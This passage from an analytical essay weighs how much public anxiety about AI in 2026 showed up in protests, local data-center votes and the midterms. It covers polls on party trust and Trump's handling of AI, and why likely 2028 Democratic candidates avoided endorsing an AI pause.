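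Low turnout suggests that few supporters of a freeze felt strongly enough, or were well enough organized, to act on it that day, but it can't show that support is low. Conditions on campuses should have been favorable, since adults under 30 had the most negative view of AI in the ABC poll. The organizers invited a comparison with the million people they say marched against nuclear weapons in 1982, but turnout was far smaller on the available counts.

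Voting is easier than protesting, which helped the data-center campaigns. Even in tiny Harwood, the losing side got 105 votes, about four times as many people as KQED saw outside OpenAI. Those voters were also deciding a specific question that affected their own town, while people at the walkout could not freeze AI by attending.

### The charge that the protests were manufactured

Critics had called AI protests artificial before the walkout. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, covered a September 18 march outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Eastman described the marchers as "small but vocal" and put "protests" in quotation marks.

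The charge could mean that professional organizers planned the event. That is true of the October walkout, which a nonprofit ran with 22 partner groups, but it is also true of most national protests, including many that represented broad public feeling. Matching T-shirts are evidence that the organizers had a budget, but they don't show that the people wearing them are insincere.

Polls show that most Americans supported a six-month AI pause and expected AI to reduce jobs well before Irreplaceable existed, so the small crowds probably don't mean that activists invented the public anxiety. This fits Irreplaceable's statement that it was founded to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI", which implies that the anger was already there. The polls don't show that the public shares Irreplaceable's remedy, however, and small crowds are what one would expect if most people worry about AI but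 haven't settled on a freeze.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Few voters ranked AI among their top issues. In The Argument's early-summer poll, 6% of registered voters named it as one of their two most important issues. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, based on polling some months before the midterms, also found that few people treated AI as a top issue. By election day, according to Ruddock, voters had many urgent concerns, including the price of groceries and gas, corruption in the Trump administration, and violence by immigration agents.

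A ranking of issues can understate AI's influence, though, because voters may put their concerns about AI under another issue. A voter angry that data centers have raised her electricity bill would probably tell an exit pollster that her main issue was the cost of living. A programmer who fears being replaced by AI might choose "jobs" or "the economy". To measure how many votes AI changed, an exit poll would need to list AI as a separate issue and preferably ask about data centers too.

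Candidates treated data centers as an issue that mattered to voters. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, called his opponent "the face of data centers". In Georgia, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996, after campaigns in which the effect of data centers on utility bills was a major issue. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, linked data centers to the general cost of living. It is hard to know how much this affected the results. In Michigan, for example, El-Sayed supported a local data-center moratorium and his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, wanted a one-year moratorium, so voters had no clearly pro-data-center candidate to reject.

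The industry gained little from its political spending. Ruddock reports that organizations linked to Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on races around the country. One affiliate spent heavily in Ohio, where voters then sided against data centers on all 21 measures.

Even on data centers, promising to halt construction may not be the most popular message. Navigator Research found a net rating of +4 for a message about slowing or stopping data-center construction and +44 for one about protecting consumers. Opposition to data centers has grown since then, which may have narrowed the gap. The result resembles the AI Policy Institute's finding that most voters prefer guardrails to a ban.

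### Party trust and Trump's ratings

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. In April, the two parties had been roughly level. The Democrats' 7-point lead is too large to be due to chance, even if only half of the sample answered the question, but it is much smaller than the share who trusted neither party. In Navigator's earlier poll, 23% trusted the Democrats and 25% trusted the Republicans.

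Opinion of Trump's handling of AI was much clearer, with 67% disapproving and 30% approving, according to International Business Times. Among Democrats, 92% disapproved, as did 75% of independents. Among Republicans, 80% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved, while the rest split 49% to 50%. MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, so about 68% of all Republicans must have approved.

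Despite that support for Trump, 54% of Republicans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said tech leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. If about 68% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI, at least a fifth of Republicans both approved and thought the government was regulating too little. They may have trusted Trump to regulate AI eventually, or approved out of loyalty.

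Some of the 67% who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI probably did so because they disapproved of him, as his general approval rating was at a record low in the same poll. The 67% therefore doesn't show support for slowing AI either.

### Why likely 2028 candidates avoided endorsing a pause

Before the midterms, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None endorsed his proposal to halt the technology, and only one answered the question directly. About half didn't respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Almost nobody criticized Sanders. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to objecting when he said "a pause is fine" but asked "then what?"

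The candidates said little, so their reasons are partly guesswork. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called Democrats "overly cautious" and speculated that they were waiting for the midterm results. Some strategists told Axios that the party's hopefuls had been slow to develop a clear message on AI. Axios had also asked whether regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI, and a candidate who backed a halt would have to answer that question for the next two years.

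The polls suggest another explanation. A large majority of voters support strict safety rules, but most abandon the idea of a halt when they can have those rules instead. Because so few voters treated AI as a top issue, candidates had little to gain from taking the risk of supporting a halt early.

Politicians were much more willing to support limits on data centers than a halt to AI. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was leading a House bill for a data-center moratorium, but her chief of staff declined to comment on halting AI. Ro Khanna wanted construction paused in three states but didn't directly address Sanders's proposal. Some Republicans also supported a pause on data centers, including Stacy Garrity, the party's nominee for governor of Pennsylvania. These politicians evidently thought voters' anger about data centers didn't amount to a demand to stop AI.

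Their caution may not last. When Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a data-center moratorium, in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked about it rejected the idea. Within a year, candidates in both parties were proposing pauses. But by then opposition to local data centers had risen sharply, and Annenberg found no similar shift in opinions of AI.
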